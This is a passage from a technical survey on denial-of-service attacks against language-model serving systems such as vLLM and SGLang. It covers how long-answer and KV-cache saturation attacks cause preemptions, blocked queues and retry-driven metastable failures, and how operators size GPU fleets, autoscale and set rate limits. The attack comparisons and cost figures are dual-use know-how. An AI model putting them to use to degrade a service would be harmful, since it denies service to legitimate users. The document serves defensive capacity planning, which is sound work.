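Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, propose limiting how many requests can start in each step, even if more would fit in memory. This staggers their growth, so fewer reach their full size at the same time.

Their condition for instability is almost the same as that of Nie and colleagues. The queue grows without bound if the memory-time arriving per step exceeds M. They leave out the memory-time of prefill, which makes up only 0.3% of the total for the ordinary request in the attack example.

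Dong and Cao first assume that the scheduler knows how long each answer will be. It sorts requests into classes by length and starts at most a fixed whole number of requests from each class per step. They prove that the cache never overflows and the queue is stable if each class's limit exceeds its arrival rate and the cache has enough room for every class to start its limit of requests in every step.

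This guarantee is very conservative for small services because the limit on requests started per step must be a whole number. In the attack example, about 0.56 ordinary requests arrive per step, so the limit must be at least one. Starting one request in every step could require about 164,000 tokens of memory, and the GPU has room for only 131,000. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for that GPU, even at 70% utilisation with no attack.

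The more realistic version doesn't require the scheduler to know answer lengths. The number of requests that can start varies randomly from step to step, and its average can be a fraction. Dong and Cao prove that overflows become extremely rare as memory grows, if the average load leaves some memory free. Their bound contains an unspecified constant, so an operator can't use it to calculate how often a particular GPU will overflow.

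In Dong and Cao's simulations with artificial requests, flow control had lower delays and higher throughput than the other schedulers they tested. However, if their arrival rates are per step, as in their model, the load was about 23% above the stability limit. In that case, the results show that flow control helps during an overload but not that it prevents one. The advantage was smaller with 50,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Dong and Cao suggest that longer requests make memory use fluctuate more, which weakens the benefit of staggering when requests start.

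When the cache overflows, their scheduler evicts the most recently started requests first. This wastes little work in normal traffic, because those requests have generated the fewest tokens. During an attack with long answers, it could favour the attacker. A request that runs for five minutes is soon older than almost all legitimate requests, so the scheduler would mostly evict those.

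## What happens to service past the saturation point

Most of the models so far keep the service rate fixed, so overload ends soon after the attack does. If an attack leaves 600 ordinary requests waiting at the 100-slot service, the backlog shrinks by 3 per second and clears in 200 seconds. Real servers often do less useful work when they are overloaded, and some stay overloaded long after the cause is gone. A large request at the front of the queue can hold up smaller ones. The server spends time restoring requests that it preempted. Users who give up leave unneeded work on the server and then send the same request again.

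### A large request at the front of the queue

By default, vLLM starts queued requests in order of arrival, checking whether each one fits in the free memory. When it reaches one that doesn't fit, it stops checking, even if smaller requests further back would fit. Every request further back therefore waits at least until enough memory is free for the one in front (Proposition 3 of *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*).

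How long a request waits for enough free cache depends on what is running. On the GPU in the memory-time example, about 143 ordinary requests run at once and 15 finish each second. If the request at the front of the queue needs 2,000 more tokens of cache than are free, it can start after about a quarter of a second.

Suppose requests with 8,192-token answers fill the cache. About 28 of them fit, at different stages of their answers, and one finishes roughly every 11 seconds. Each finished request frees 8,704 tokens, but the running requests grow by about 8,200 tokens in those 11 seconds, which leaves about 500 for all the waiting requests.

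SGLang, another widely used serving system, can stop admitting requests from its queue before memory is full. It reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens per admitted request. If users allow long answers, about 32 requests can reserve an entire cache of 131,000 tokens, even if most of the answers turn out to be short.

### The cost of preemption

When the running requests outgrow the cache, vLLM preempts the one that started most recently and puts it back at the front of the queue. Older versions moved its keys and values to ordinary computer memory and copied them back later, which takes time proportional to their size. Newer versions delete and then recompute them from the prompt and the part of the answer already written.

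Recomputing works like prefill, so it is much faster than writing the answer the first time. With the step times Li, Wang and Si measured on an H800, recomputing 4,608 tokens takes about 0.1 seconds of extra GPU time, the same as eight decode steps with a full cache. For very long texts, the time can grow with the square of the length.

A single preemption therefore adds fairly little overhead, but preemptions tend to repeat because one more token can overflow a full cache. The preempted request also cannot restart until the cache has room for its entire text, so it may now be the large request that blocks the queue.

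### Saturation experiments on vLLM

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* ran its main tests on vLLM 0.11.2 with one L40S GPU, while ordinary users sent short instructions as a Poisson process. It compared its own saturation attack with LoopLLM, ExtendAttack and other earlier attacks, which only make answers long. The saturation attack keeps the KV cache nearly full, so the next request often can't start and the scheduler keeps preempting running ones. The table gives the effect on ordinary users, averaged over five runs.

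| Model | Attack | Mean TTFT (seconds) | 99th-percentile TTFT (seconds) | Preemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0 |
| | LoopLLM | 1.80 | 58.05 | 1,104 |
| | ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 11.90 | 538 |
| | Saturation | 11.05 | 400.13 | 618 |
| Gemma3-12B | None | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0 |
| | LoopLLM | 3.46 | 36.83 | 3,414 |
| | ExtendAttack | 10.55 | 52.71 | 3,179 |
| | Saturation | 97.83 | 167.73 | 1,367 |
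| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0 |
| | LoopLLM | 1.07 | 0.56 | 89 |
| | ExtendAttack | 13.29 | 220.58 | 773 |
| | Saturation | 5.31 | 110.27 | 1,098 |

Delays on Qwen3-8B were very uneven. The slowest 1% of requests waited at least 400 seconds, which accounts for at least 4 of the 11 seconds in the mean. On Gemma3-12B the mean is much closer to the 99th percentile, and probably a third or more of ordinary users waited over a minute. Users who did get a first token then received the rest slowly, because the saturation attack raised mean time per output token from 35 to 194 milliseconds on Qwen3-8B and from 68 to 244 on Gemma3-12B.

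The number of preemptions is a poor predictor of how long people wait. LoopLLM caused the most preemptions on Gemma3-12B but the smallest delay of the three attacks in the table. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, a version of the saturation attack that only filled the cache caused 854 preemptions and a mean TTFT of 3.6 seconds, while the full version caused 268 preemptions and a mean of 12.1 seconds. The blocked queue therefore seems to contribute more to TTFT than preemptions do.

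The attack's effect also depends on the kind of ordinary traffic. When the researchers replaced the short instructions with longer conversations, the saturation attack raised mean TTFT on Qwen3-8B to only 2.6 seconds, but TPOT rose to 254 milliseconds.

### When long answers alone cause delays

The table only partly supports the claim in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that attacks that only lengthen answers are "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems. One earlier attack, Engorgio, caused no preemptions on any of the three models and left mean TTFT at 0.10 to 0.13 seconds. But LoopLLM raised mean TTFT 12-fold on Qwen3-8B, and ExtendAttack raised it about 80-fold on Gemma3-12B. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack delayed users more than the saturation attack in the table, although a version that combined the two attacks raised the mean further, to 16 seconds.

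Even in the mildest LoopLLM result, some requests waited a long time. On the DeepSeek model, the mean TTFT of 1.07 seconds is higher than the 99th percentile of 0.56 seconds, so the slowest 1% of requests must have waited more than 50 seconds on average.

The claim is even weaker on SGLang. With Gemma3-12B, LoopLLM raised mean TTFT to 267 seconds, and the saturation attack raised it to 212 seconds. Engorgio, which did not affect this model's TTFT on vLLM, raised it to 201 seconds. The researchers attribute this to the space that SGLang reserves for future tokens.

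The claim does hold when the KV cache has room and enough slots are free, as in the isolation experiment. In the main vLLM tests, every large rise in TTFT came with preemptions. A few preemptions can have little effect on TTFT, though. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoopLLM caused 86 preemptions, yet mean TTFT stayed slightly below its normal 144 milliseconds.

The researchers attribute the Llama result to answers that ended early and a context limit of 8,192 tokens. The model accepts much longer texts, so the limit was probably a setting of the test server. Either way, requests that cause long delays on one server can be harmless on another.

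### Peak traffic and added GPUs

The researchers also tested the saturation attack with traffic patterns from BurstGPT, a data set of about 10 million real requests. At busy times, the attack succeeded at 40% lower cost, because ordinary requests already filled part of the cache.

The memory-time formula gives a similar result. In the earlier example, if legitimate traffic rises from 70% to 82% of capacity, the critical rate falls by 40%, from 1.7 to 1.0 long requests a minute.

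In another test, the researchers split the model across two, four or eight GPUs and kept the attack strength fixed. Going from two to four GPUs reduced TTFT considerably, and the attack no longer caused repeated preemptions. With eight GPUs, the attack had little effect.

Cache space grows faster than the number of GPUs in such a set-up because the model's parameters take up the same total space however many GPUs share them. Eight L40S cards running Qwen3-8B should have room for roughly 12 times as much cache as one. The test shows that a larger server can withstand an attack of a given size, but an attacker could also launch a larger one.

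### A small model of retries

Users who fail to get an answer often try again, so failures raise the arrival rate. Let λ_l be the rate of new legitimate requests and *p* the fraction of attempts that fail. If users retry each request up to R times, the rate of attempts is:

attempts per second = λ_l × (1 + p + p² + … + p^R)

The 100-slot service receives 7 new requests per second. If clients retry each failed request up to three times, the service receives about 13 attempts per second when half of all attempts fail and 28 when all of them fail.

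Suppose first that the service has no queue and refuses excess requests immediately, without using any capacity. Under the earlier attack of 9 long requests a minute, refused users retry, which causes more refusals, until the service receives about 10 legitimate attempts per second and refuses 32% of them. Only about 1% of users fail four times in a row, because the attacker in this example doesn't retry and loses slots to users who do. The overload ends once the attack stops and its last requests finish, because the service can complete 10 requests per second and users need only 7 completed, no matter how often they retry.

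Timeouts change the outcome. Suppose the service has a long queue, users give up after 60 seconds without a first token, and the service doesn't notice when they leave. After seven or eight minutes of the same attack, more than 600 requests are waiting. The service couldn't clear them in 60 seconds even with all 100 slots free for ordinary requests, so new attempts time out. Retries then turn seven requests per second into 28 attempts per second. The service completes 10 of these per second, all for users who have already gone, and it keeps doing so after the attack ends.

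The same legitimate traffic can therefore produce a working service or a useless one, depending on what happened earlier. If μ is the rate at which the service completes ordinary requests, the overload can sustain itself when:

λ_l × (R + 1) > μ

With three retries, the overload can continue after the attack ends if legitimate traffic alone uses more than 25% of capacity, or 50% with one retry. The queue must also be long enough for waits to exceed the timeout. If the 100-slot service had only 100 waiting places, the longest wait would be about 10 seconds once the attack requests had finished, and the service would recover.

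### Overload that outlasts its cause

Engineers call this kind of lasting breakdown a metastable failure. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* that ordinary M/M/1 queues don't have such failures, which may explain why queueing theorists have paid little attention to these failures.

One simulation modeled a server that completes 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5, with a 9-second timeout and three retries. Arrivals rose to 20 per second for 200 seconds and then returned to normal. The queue was still full 600 seconds later. Reducing new arrivals to 8 per second let the server recover quickly.

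The small model above describes the worst case, in which every attempt fails. It would predict no recovery at 8 requests per second, because four attempts per request would still make 32 attempts per second. But the simulated queue held only about 100 requests, so waits were close to the 9-second timeout and some attempts probably succeeded by chance.

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found the same effect on a real server. They ran Qwen2.5-7B with vLLM on one H100 GPU and sent requests at 60% of the server's capacity. They raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to 60% for 12 minutes. Clients gave up after 120 seconds and retried up to three times.

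Without retries, service recovered within eight or nine minutes of the surge. With retries, no request sent during those 12 minutes received an answer in time. For most of this period, the server's throughput was 95–98% of its capacity, but its goodput, the rate of requests completed soon enough to be useful, was zero.

Cancelling a request when its user left was not enough to fix the problem. With cancellation in place, the queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a typical retry reached the GPU less than half a second before its deadline. The server began to process the prompt, cancelled the request and received another retry. In the traced runs, 79–85% of the prompt tokens the server computed were for requests it later cancelled. Only 13–15% of the requests sent in the 12 minutes after the surge received an answer, mostly after new requests had stopped arriving.

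The size of the surge made a clear difference. Zhang and Wang tested three models without cancellation:

| Peak rate (multiple of capacity) | Time needed to clear the backlog at full capacity | Models that recovered with retries on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 54 seconds | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 107 seconds | 2 of 3 |
| 2.7 | 182 seconds | 0 of 3 |

The change comes near the 120-second deadline, consistent with the small model, though each model was run only once at each level. Queue length also mattered. On Qwen2.5-7B, limiting vLLM to 100 requests at a time restored service after the largest surge. A limit of 338, about as many as the server could complete in 120 seconds, restored it in only half the runs.

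Zhang and Wang used artificial prompts and clients that all behaved alike. If clients waited longer before giving up, it would take a larger backlog to start the same cycle, about ten minutes with a 600-second deadline.

### When capacity itself falls

Retries sustain an overload by adding work. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) distinguishes these overloads from ones that reduce the server's capacity. In the 100-slot example, if a long queue cut the completion rate from 10 requests per second to 6, then 7 arrivals per second would keep the queue long indefinitely, even without retries.

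Agents can cause this through prefix caching, in which the service keeps the keys and values from one turn of a session so that the next turn only has to process the new tokens. Valse and Jannesari (2026), in *Inside the Trap*, tested sessions in which an average turn had to process 551 prompt tokens if the earlier text was still in the cache and about 11,100 if it wasn't. They added 200 sessions within a minute. The new sessions pushed the old ones out of the cache, which made every turn slower. By the time an agent sent its next turn, the service had deleted that session's keys and values again.

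In all 30 runs with a burst of sessions, the cache was still useless when the test ended more than two hours later. Without the burst, the same servers handled the same traffic normally. The runs covered vLLM and SGLang, two types of GPU and two models. In one configuration, bursts of 40 sessions did no lasting harm and bursts of 60 always did.

A stuck server's completion rate also overstates the traffic at which it can recover. Stuck servers completed more sessions per second than they could have sustained without the cache, because the sessions that finished were mostly short. In three runs, Valse and Jannesari reduced arrivals below the completion rate but not below the sustainable rate, and all three servers stayed stuck.

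Polin and Efremov (2026), in *Dynamic model of an information system with a threshold adaptive protection operator*, set out to model a server under attack whose processing rate falls as its queue grows. But the rate in their equation is μ₀L/(1 + L), where L is the queue length and μ₀ the maximum rate. This rate always rises as the queue grows, from 50% of the maximum at L = 1 to 91% at L = 10. If arrivals stay below μ₀, the queue always returns to the same level, so the model can't reproduce an overload that outlasts its cause. The server's protection variable also doesn't appear in the queue equation.

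Polin and Efremov simulated three attacks and compared the model with attack traffic from CICDDoS2019, a public data set recorded in a laboratory. They also used that traffic as the model's input, so the resemblance is weak evidence for the model. They didn't test the model on a running system or with a language model.

### Short bursts and slow controllers

Some services use a controller that admits a smaller share of requests when utilisation gets too high. Guirguis, Bestavros and colleagues (2007), in *Adversarial exploits of end-systems adaptation dynamics*, show that short bursts can exploit the time the controller takes to adjust, and call these reduction-of-quality attacks. An earlier version of the work, *Reduction of Quality (RoQ) Attacks on Internet End-Systems*, emphasises that the attacker needs only a small, unsuspicious fraction of the server's capacity.

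Their model updates the admitted share once per second:

new share = old share + K × (target utilisation − measured utilisation)

In one example, 100 legitimate requests arrive per second and the controller normally admits 87.5% of them. The server can complete 90 per second, but only 70 when it is overloaded. A burst pushes utilisation from its target of 70% to 100%. With K = 0.01, the controller then lowers the admitted share by only 0.3 percentage points per second, so it takes nearly a minute to get down to 70 requests per second, and the backlog grows in the meantime. By the time the server clears the backlog, the controller is admitting too few requests, and it takes time to raise the share again.

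In the model, each attack request causes the server to refuse more than 100 legitimate ones. Only 5,000 legitimate requests arrive in the 50 seconds between bursts, so a ratio that high is possible only if each burst has fewer than 50 attack requests.

Guirguis and colleagues measured a much lower ratio on a real Linux web server, where two bursts of 800 requests caused about 8 refusals per attack request. The server needed more than six minutes to return to normal after the first burst. A request normally took about 20 milliseconds, so each burst needed about 16 seconds of work, less than 3% of the time between the two bursts. Adding this average load to the utilisation formula would barely change the result.

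When the controller's measurements were delayed by about 60 seconds, the ratio rose above 18. A larger K reduces the damage but also makes the controller overreact to small changes in normal traffic.

The web server was especially vulnerable because it started work on every admitted request at once. Guirguis and colleagues note that a fixed limit on simultaneous requests reduces the damage but can leave capacity unused. The batch limit in a language-model service offers similar protection, but requests already in the batch can still outgrow the KV cache.

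## How much capacity to hold against an attack

An operator can avoid most of these failures by running enough GPUs that an attack never fills them. The number depends on the traffic, how much work one GPU can complete, and how close to full the operator is willing to run the fleet.

### Sizing the fleet

Dividing the arrival rate of one kind of request by the rate at which a GPU completes such requests gives the number of GPUs this traffic would keep fully busy. The operator adds these numbers for legitimate and attack requests and divides by the target utilisation:

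N = (λ_l/μ_l + λ_a/μ_a) / ρ_target

Here μ_l and μ_a are the rates at which one GPU could complete legitimate or attack requests if it received only that kind. Without an attack, the rule is the one Nie and colleagues suggest for choosing the number of GPUs. Their formula for changing workloads combines different kinds of request in the same way, but they tested it only on workloads that ran one after another.

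In practice, the steps are:

1. Record the arrival time, prompt length and answer length of every request.
2. Calculate the mean memory-time of the legitimate requests, measure the step time of a nearly full GPU, and use both to find μ_l.
3. Decide what rate and length of attack requests the service should withstand, and find μ_a in the same way.
4. Choose the target utilisation from the largest share of refusals or the longest wait that users will accept.
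5. Calculate N for the busiest period and round up.

Step 3 involves the most guesswork. An operator that has been attacked before can identify the attack requests in its logs and measure λ_a. Otherwise it has to assume a rate.

Step 1 requires individual lengths because memory-time grows with the square of the answer length, so an average understates the effect of long answers. For example, if every prompt has 512 tokens and every answer has 256, the GPU in the memory-time example completes 21.4 requests per second. If instead 90% of answers have 100 tokens and 10% have 1,660, the average answer is still 256 tokens, but the GPU completes only 12.9 requests per second.

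With answers of exactly 256 tokens, 150 legitimate requests per second would keep 7.0 of these GPUs fully busy. At a target utilisation of 80%, the service needs 9 GPUs. One attack request per second with an 8,192-token answer would keep another 10.7 GPUs fully busy, raising the number needed to 23. The attack makes up 0.7% of the requests and 60% of the load.

| Long attack requests per second | GPUs for 150 legitimate requests per second | GPUs for 300 legitimate requests per second |
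|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 25 |
| 1 | 23 | 31 |
| 5 | 76 | 85 |

These fleet sizes depend heavily on the capacity estimates, and the figure of 21.4 ordinary requests per second is probably too high. The step times of Li, Wang and Si imply that a long request creates 136 times the load of an ordinary one, rather than 230 times. At that ratio, the fleet of 23 would shrink to 17.

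GPUs also break down. *inference-fleet-sim* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a program for planning GPU fleets, divides the number needed by the share in working order. If 5% are out of service on average, an operator that needs 23 has to own 25.

### Choosing the target utilisation

For a limit on refusals, the Erlang B formula gives the target directly, such as 84% for 100 slots and a loss of 1%. For a limit on waiting, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FleetOpt*, use an approximation for the wait that only 1% of requests exceed:

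99th-percentile wait ≈ ln(C/0.01) × (1 + v²) / (2(cμ − λ))

C is the probability that a request has to wait, c is the number of slots, μ is the rate at which one slot completes requests, and v is the standard deviation of service time divided by its mean. If C is below 1%, the 99th-percentile wait is zero.

In the 100-slot service, two 300-second attack requests a minute raise utilisation to 80%, and the formula gives a 99th-percentile wait of about 0.8 seconds. Four a minute raise utilisation to 90% and the 99th-percentile wait to about 11 seconds, although the mean wait is still below one second. An operator that promises short waits to 99% of its users would therefore choose a target utilisation near 80%.

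The utilisation target also has to leave room for errors in the capacity estimate. Nie and colleagues mention 90% as a possible target, but their formula overestimated capacity by 8.4% in one test. With an error of that size, actual utilisation would be 98% when the plan was 90%, and 87% when the plan was 80%. Both planning tools by Chen and colleagues cap utilisation at 85%.

### Peak traffic

An operator that sizes its fleet for average traffic has little or no spare capacity when traffic is heaviest. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) reports peak arrival rates 2 to 20 times the mean in public records of requests from Microsoft, Alibaba and others.

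Suppose legitimate traffic averages 150 requests per second and peaks at 300, so the operator buys 18 GPUs. This fleet can handle about 41 long attack requests a minute at average traffic before it exceeds 80% utilisation, but only two at the peak.

The length of a peak also affects how many GPUs the operator needs. A queue can absorb a burst of a few seconds, so the operator needs to size capacity only for peaks that last longer than users will wait. Buying enough GPUs for the busiest second of the year would waste money.

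### Large pools and small ones

A large shared pool keeps its advantage over several small ones well beyond 100 slots. At 1% loss, the Erlang B formula allows 97% utilisation with 1,000 slots, compared with 84% with 100. The spare capacity needed for random variation grows roughly with the square root of the load.

In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, traffic grew 16-fold, from 25 to 400 requests per second, while the number of GPUs grew only from 4 to 23. Most of the saving came below 100 requests per second. Between 100 and 400, the fleet grew nearly in proportion to traffic, from 7 GPUs to 23. *FleetOpt* explains that waits almost disappear in very large pools, so the cap on utilisation determines the number of GPUs.

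This efficiency makes an attack easier relative to the size of the service. At a loss of 1%, the 1,000-slot service has about 29 spare slots, while the 100-slot service has 16. The larger service handles more than eleven times the traffic, but only about 5.8 long attack requests a minute would bring it to its stability limit, compared with 3.2 for the smaller one. At that limit, the larger service would refuse about 2.5% of requests and the smaller one 7.6%. Still, an operator that raises its target utilisation as it grows should set aside separate capacity for attacks.

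Splitting a GPU pool by request length can help when lengths vary greatly. Chen and colleagues simulated 24 H100 GPUs serving coding agents at about 30% utilisation. The 99th-percentile time to first token was 1,052 milliseconds, just above the target of 1,000. They attribute this delay to long requests that held slots for minutes. With one more GPU and separate pools for short and long requests, the 99th percentile fell to 17 milliseconds in the short pool and 147 in the long one.

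The evidence for the split is mixed, though. The traffic was synthetic, and in another test on the same 25 GPUs, sending requests to the pools at random gave a lower 99th percentile (292 milliseconds) than sorting them by length (495 milliseconds).

Sorting requests by length would also concentrate an attack. *FleetOpt* assigns each request to a pool by the sum of its prompt length and maximum answer length, so requests that allow long answers go to the long pool. Users with short requests keep their service, but legitimate users with long documents share a smaller pool with the attacker.

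### Outlasting an attacker

The case for buying enough capacity to survive an attack predates language models. In *Can We Beat DDoS Attacks in Clouds?*, Yu, Tian and colleagues (2014) treat an attack as a competition that the side with more resources wins. They argue that a cloud provider has far more resources than any attacker, so it can lend a customer enough idle machines to survive.

In Yu and colleagues' model, all traffic passes through a filter that removes attack packets before they reach the customer's server. During an attack, the cloud copies the filter until packets get through as quickly as they normally would. Yu and colleagues model the filters as an M/M/m queue, in which each filter is one of *m* servers and there is unlimited room for waiting packets. If a website normally receives 9 requests per second and each filter can process 10, a load 50 times as large requires 46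 filters.

Yu and colleagues estimated the cost at about $50 for a day-long attack, using Amazon's prices at the time. Typical attacks lasted about five minutes, so they put the usual cost at less than $1 a month. They did not test the method on a real cloud.

The argument holds only if the attack has an upper limit and the defender can add machines in time and afford them. Yu and colleagues support the first condition with evidence that attackers controlled at most a few thousand active machines at once, and they take 500 requests per second as a typical attack. For a language model, one long request per second requires 14 more GPUs and each additional request per second requires about 13 more, so a limit on the number of attacking machines offers little protection.

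Yu and colleagues also assume a perfect filter, so the customer's own server never has to process attack requests. A language-model service often can't recognise a long request until it has generated much of the answer, so it has to add copies of the model, which cost much more and take longer to start than copies of a filter.

### Adding GPUs in time

The second premise depends on how quickly a new replica, another running copy of the model, can start. Liu and Hu (2026), in *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving*, give a range of two to ten minutes, because the replica has to load many gigabytes of model parameters. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for about 70 billion and 300 seconds for more than 400 billion. Kabakibo and colleagues measured 20 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter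 model, but their figure excludes the time to start the container and fetch the parameters over a network.

In the example, one long attack request per second would fill the KV caches of the nine GPUs after about two minutes. A queue with 1,000 places would fill roughly a minute later. If the operator's software orders more GPUs when requests begin to wait, and the new GPUs take three minutes to start, they would be ready about five minutes into the attack, after the service had been refusing requests for about two minutes. If they took 50 seconds to start, they would be ready at about the time the queue fills.

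If extra GPUs arrive late, they may also face more work than the sizing formula predicts, because users retry requests that time out. If every attempt times out and users retry three times, 150 new requests per second become 600 attempts per second. Together with the attack, these would keep nearly 39 GPUs fully busy, so a fleet of 23 would not be enough.

Liu and Hu tested whether autoscaling, in which software adds and removes replicas as the load changes, can avoid this delay by predicting traffic. They simulated bursts that raised arrivals from 5 to 15 requests per second, with new replicas taking three minutes to start. The table gives the share of completed requests that waited more than two seconds for the first token.

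| What the autoscaler uses | Requests over two seconds | Average replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Current requests per second | 52.5% | 2.1 |
| Current tokens per second | 20.9% | 4.8 |
| Predicted tokens per second | 1.4% | 9.9 |
| Predicted tokens per second plus a safety margin | 0.5% | 9.5 |
| No scaling, 8 replicas chosen with hindsight | 0.2% | 8.0 |

Having enough replicas from the start gave the best result, but prediction also helped considerably. On a real cluster with an artificial start-up delay of 60 seconds, prediction cut the share of slow requests from 63.5% to 3.7%. The predictive controller ordered new replicas about 45 seconds earlier than one that reacted to the queue.

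These tests used ordinary traffic, and an attack with long answers could cause the same autoscaler to add too few GPUs. In the fleet example, one attack request per second raises output tokens per second by 21%, so an autoscaler that tracks tokens would go from 9 GPUs to 11, but the memory-time load rises by 153%. An operator autoscaling against such attacks should therefore also track how full the KV cache is. Liu and Hu found that tracking it added little in normal traffic, where cache use and token rates rise together.

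The autoscaler predicts load by extending the current trend. It can't anticipate a flood that starts at full strength, because there is no earlier trend to extend. A stream of long requests builds up over several minutes, which leaves more time to respond.

*Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) describes a faster method, which switches GPUs from one model to another within seconds. Switching avoids a full start-up but takes capacity from the other model's users, so it works only if that model has GPUs to spare.

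Adding hardware doesn't always reduce the downtime from an attack in proportion. In *Scale Inside-Out*, Somani, Gaur and colleagues (2017) attacked an image-conversion website with 5,000 requests, 500 at a time. Doubling the server's processors and memory cut the downtime from 2,481 seconds to 931, but doubling them again left it at 971. They attribute this to competition for resources inside the server, where the attack also slowed the program meant to detect it. Separate GPU replicas compete less with each other, and in the earlier test with up to eight GPUs, extra hardware could absorb an attack of fixed strength.

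### Who can afford it longer

Chen and colleagues put the rental price of A100 and H100 GPUs at $1.50 to $7.00 an hour, and use $2.21 for an A100. At that price, the 14 extra GPUs in the example cost about $31 an hour, or $743 a day. This is about 15 times the daily cost that Yu and colleagues estimated for an attack with 500 requests per second, though the attack in the example has only one request per second.

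An attacker that pays by the token and sends one request per second, each with 8,192 output tokens, is billed for 29.5 million output tokens an hour. If the price is above about $1.05 per million output tokens, the attacker spends more than the provider, ignoring charges for prompts. Its payments then cover the extra GPUs, provided that the GPUs arrive in time.

Prices based on ordinary traffic may be lower than that. In the example, serving ordinary requests on nine GPUs costs about $0.14 per million output tokens, about a seventh as much, because short answers hold less memory per token. If the provider charges three times this cost, the attacker pays about $13 an hour and the provider spends $31. Under a free plan or a flat subscription, the attacker pays nothing extra per request.

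If the provider can't add GPUs quickly enough, it has to keep the 14 running all year, at a cost of about $271,000, while the attacker pays only for the hours it attacks. The reserve is easier to justify if it also covers traffic peaks and hardware failures, but capacity already in use for a peak can't absorb an attack.

Automatic scaling limits the cost of keeping spare capacity running but exposes the operator to large bills. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of research on running language models in data centres, mentions attacks that trigger scaling to exhaust a customer's budget. Capping the number of servers limits the bill, but once the service reaches the cap, further load again makes users wait.

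### Outages in 2025 and 2026

The available figures on real outages of language-model services mostly count complaints, which don't measure the size of an attack. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by the company Ookla of US reports to Downdetector, a website where users report problems with online services. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than 10 times its median number of reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, the total rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

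Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. It had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period and made the threshold easier to cross later. The counts also reflect the number of users and don't distinguish attacks from heavy demand or software faults.

Individual incidents are no more informative. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers identified no common cause for the outages on 3 September 2026. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disruption at DeepSeek-R1's launch to ordinary demand but give no arrival rates.

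A limited news search found no provider report from 2025 or 2026 that separates attack traffic from ordinary demand or gives arrival rates for either, although such reports may exist. To check the sizing formula against a real attack, researchers would need the arrival rates and lengths of attack and ordinary requests, the number of GPUs in service, and the resulting waits and refusals. Without such data, they can test the models only in laboratories and simulations, and operators have little evidence for choosing λ_a.

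## Setting rate limits and admission rules from the thresholds

Buying enough GPUs to absorb an attack is often too expensive. An operator can instead limit how much work each customer may send and choose which waiting requests to run first. The capacity formulas give a starting point for both.

### The basic condition

An attacker's load depends on how many accounts it holds, how many requests each account may send and how much work each request brings. The service stays below its stability limit if:

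accounts × allowed requests per account × work per request < headroom

For attacks with long answers, the best unit of work is memory-time, the number of cache tokens a request holds, summed over its processing steps. Suppose a service has ten of the GPUs from the one-GPU example, and legitimate traffic uses 70% of their capacity. Each GPU supplies about 211 million token-steps a minute, so the unused 30% is about 634 million across all ten. An attack request with 512 prompt tokens and 8,192 output tokens needs 37.75 million, so the service has room for about 17 such requests a minute.

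If the operator allows 10 requests a minute per account, one attacking account stays within the headroom, but two exceed it because 20 long requests need 755 million token-steps. The *ThinkTrap* paper describes 10 requests a minute as a typical limit for commercial services but cites no provider's documentation.

The true limit could be higher or lower than 17 a minute. If a long request creates 136 times the load of an ordinary one instead of 230 times, as the H800 measurements imply, the limit rises to about 28 and the attacker needs three accounts. But an operator that wants to keep utilisation below 80% can admit only 5.6 long requests a minute, which a single account can exceed.

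The operator can also start from the number of accounts it expects an attacker to hold. If it expects 100, each account may use at most 6.3 million token-steps a minute, which is enough for about 39 ordinary requests a minute or one long request every six minutes.

The service couldn't provide this allowance to everyone at once. Its ten GPUs can support only about 330 accounts at their full allowance, while its normal traffic of 9,000 ordinary requests a minute might come from thousands of people. Limits per account work because most customers stay far below them. When too many customers are busy at once, the service still has to decide whom to serve.

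### What to count

The table compares four kinds of limit on the same ten GPUs. Each limit is just high enough for a customer who sends about 10 ordinary requests a minute, each with 512 prompt tokens and 256 output tokens.

| Limit per account | Long attack requests it allows | Accounts needed to exceed the headroom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 requests a minute | 10 a minute | 2 |
| 7,680 tokens a minute | One every 68 seconds | 20 |
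| 2 requests at a time | One every two and a half minutes | 43 |
| 1.64 million token-steps a minute | One every 23 minutes | 386 |

A limit on the number of requests is easy to explain and to check on arrival, but it ignores how long each one is, so it had almost no effect in the Chatter Attack test. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adds that such limits waste capacity because they restrict customers even when GPUs are idle.

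A token limit accounts for length but counts prompt and output tokens equally. A request with 8,192 prompt tokens and 512 output tokens uses as much of the allowance as one with 512 prompt tokens and 8,192 output tokens, although the second needs more than eight times the memory-time. Counting each output token twice makes the second request use 1.8 times as much of the allowance as the first, which is still far less than the difference in memory-time.

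An operator can limit simultaneous requests without knowing how long each answer will be, because a long request occupies one of the customer's places until it finishes. However, the limit counts a long request the same as an ordinary one, although the long request in the example holds 7.2 times as much cache on average.

Memory-time best matches the resource that long answers exhaust. It is harder for customers to understand, since doubling the length of an answer can nearly quadruple the memory-time it uses. It also captures little of the computation needed to read prompts, so an operator would still need a token or request limit against floods of short requests.

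Large providers combine several units in their rate limits. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published limits in both requests and tokens per minute, and Anthropic set separate limits for input and output tokens. The limits depended on the model and the customer's tier.

### Token buckets

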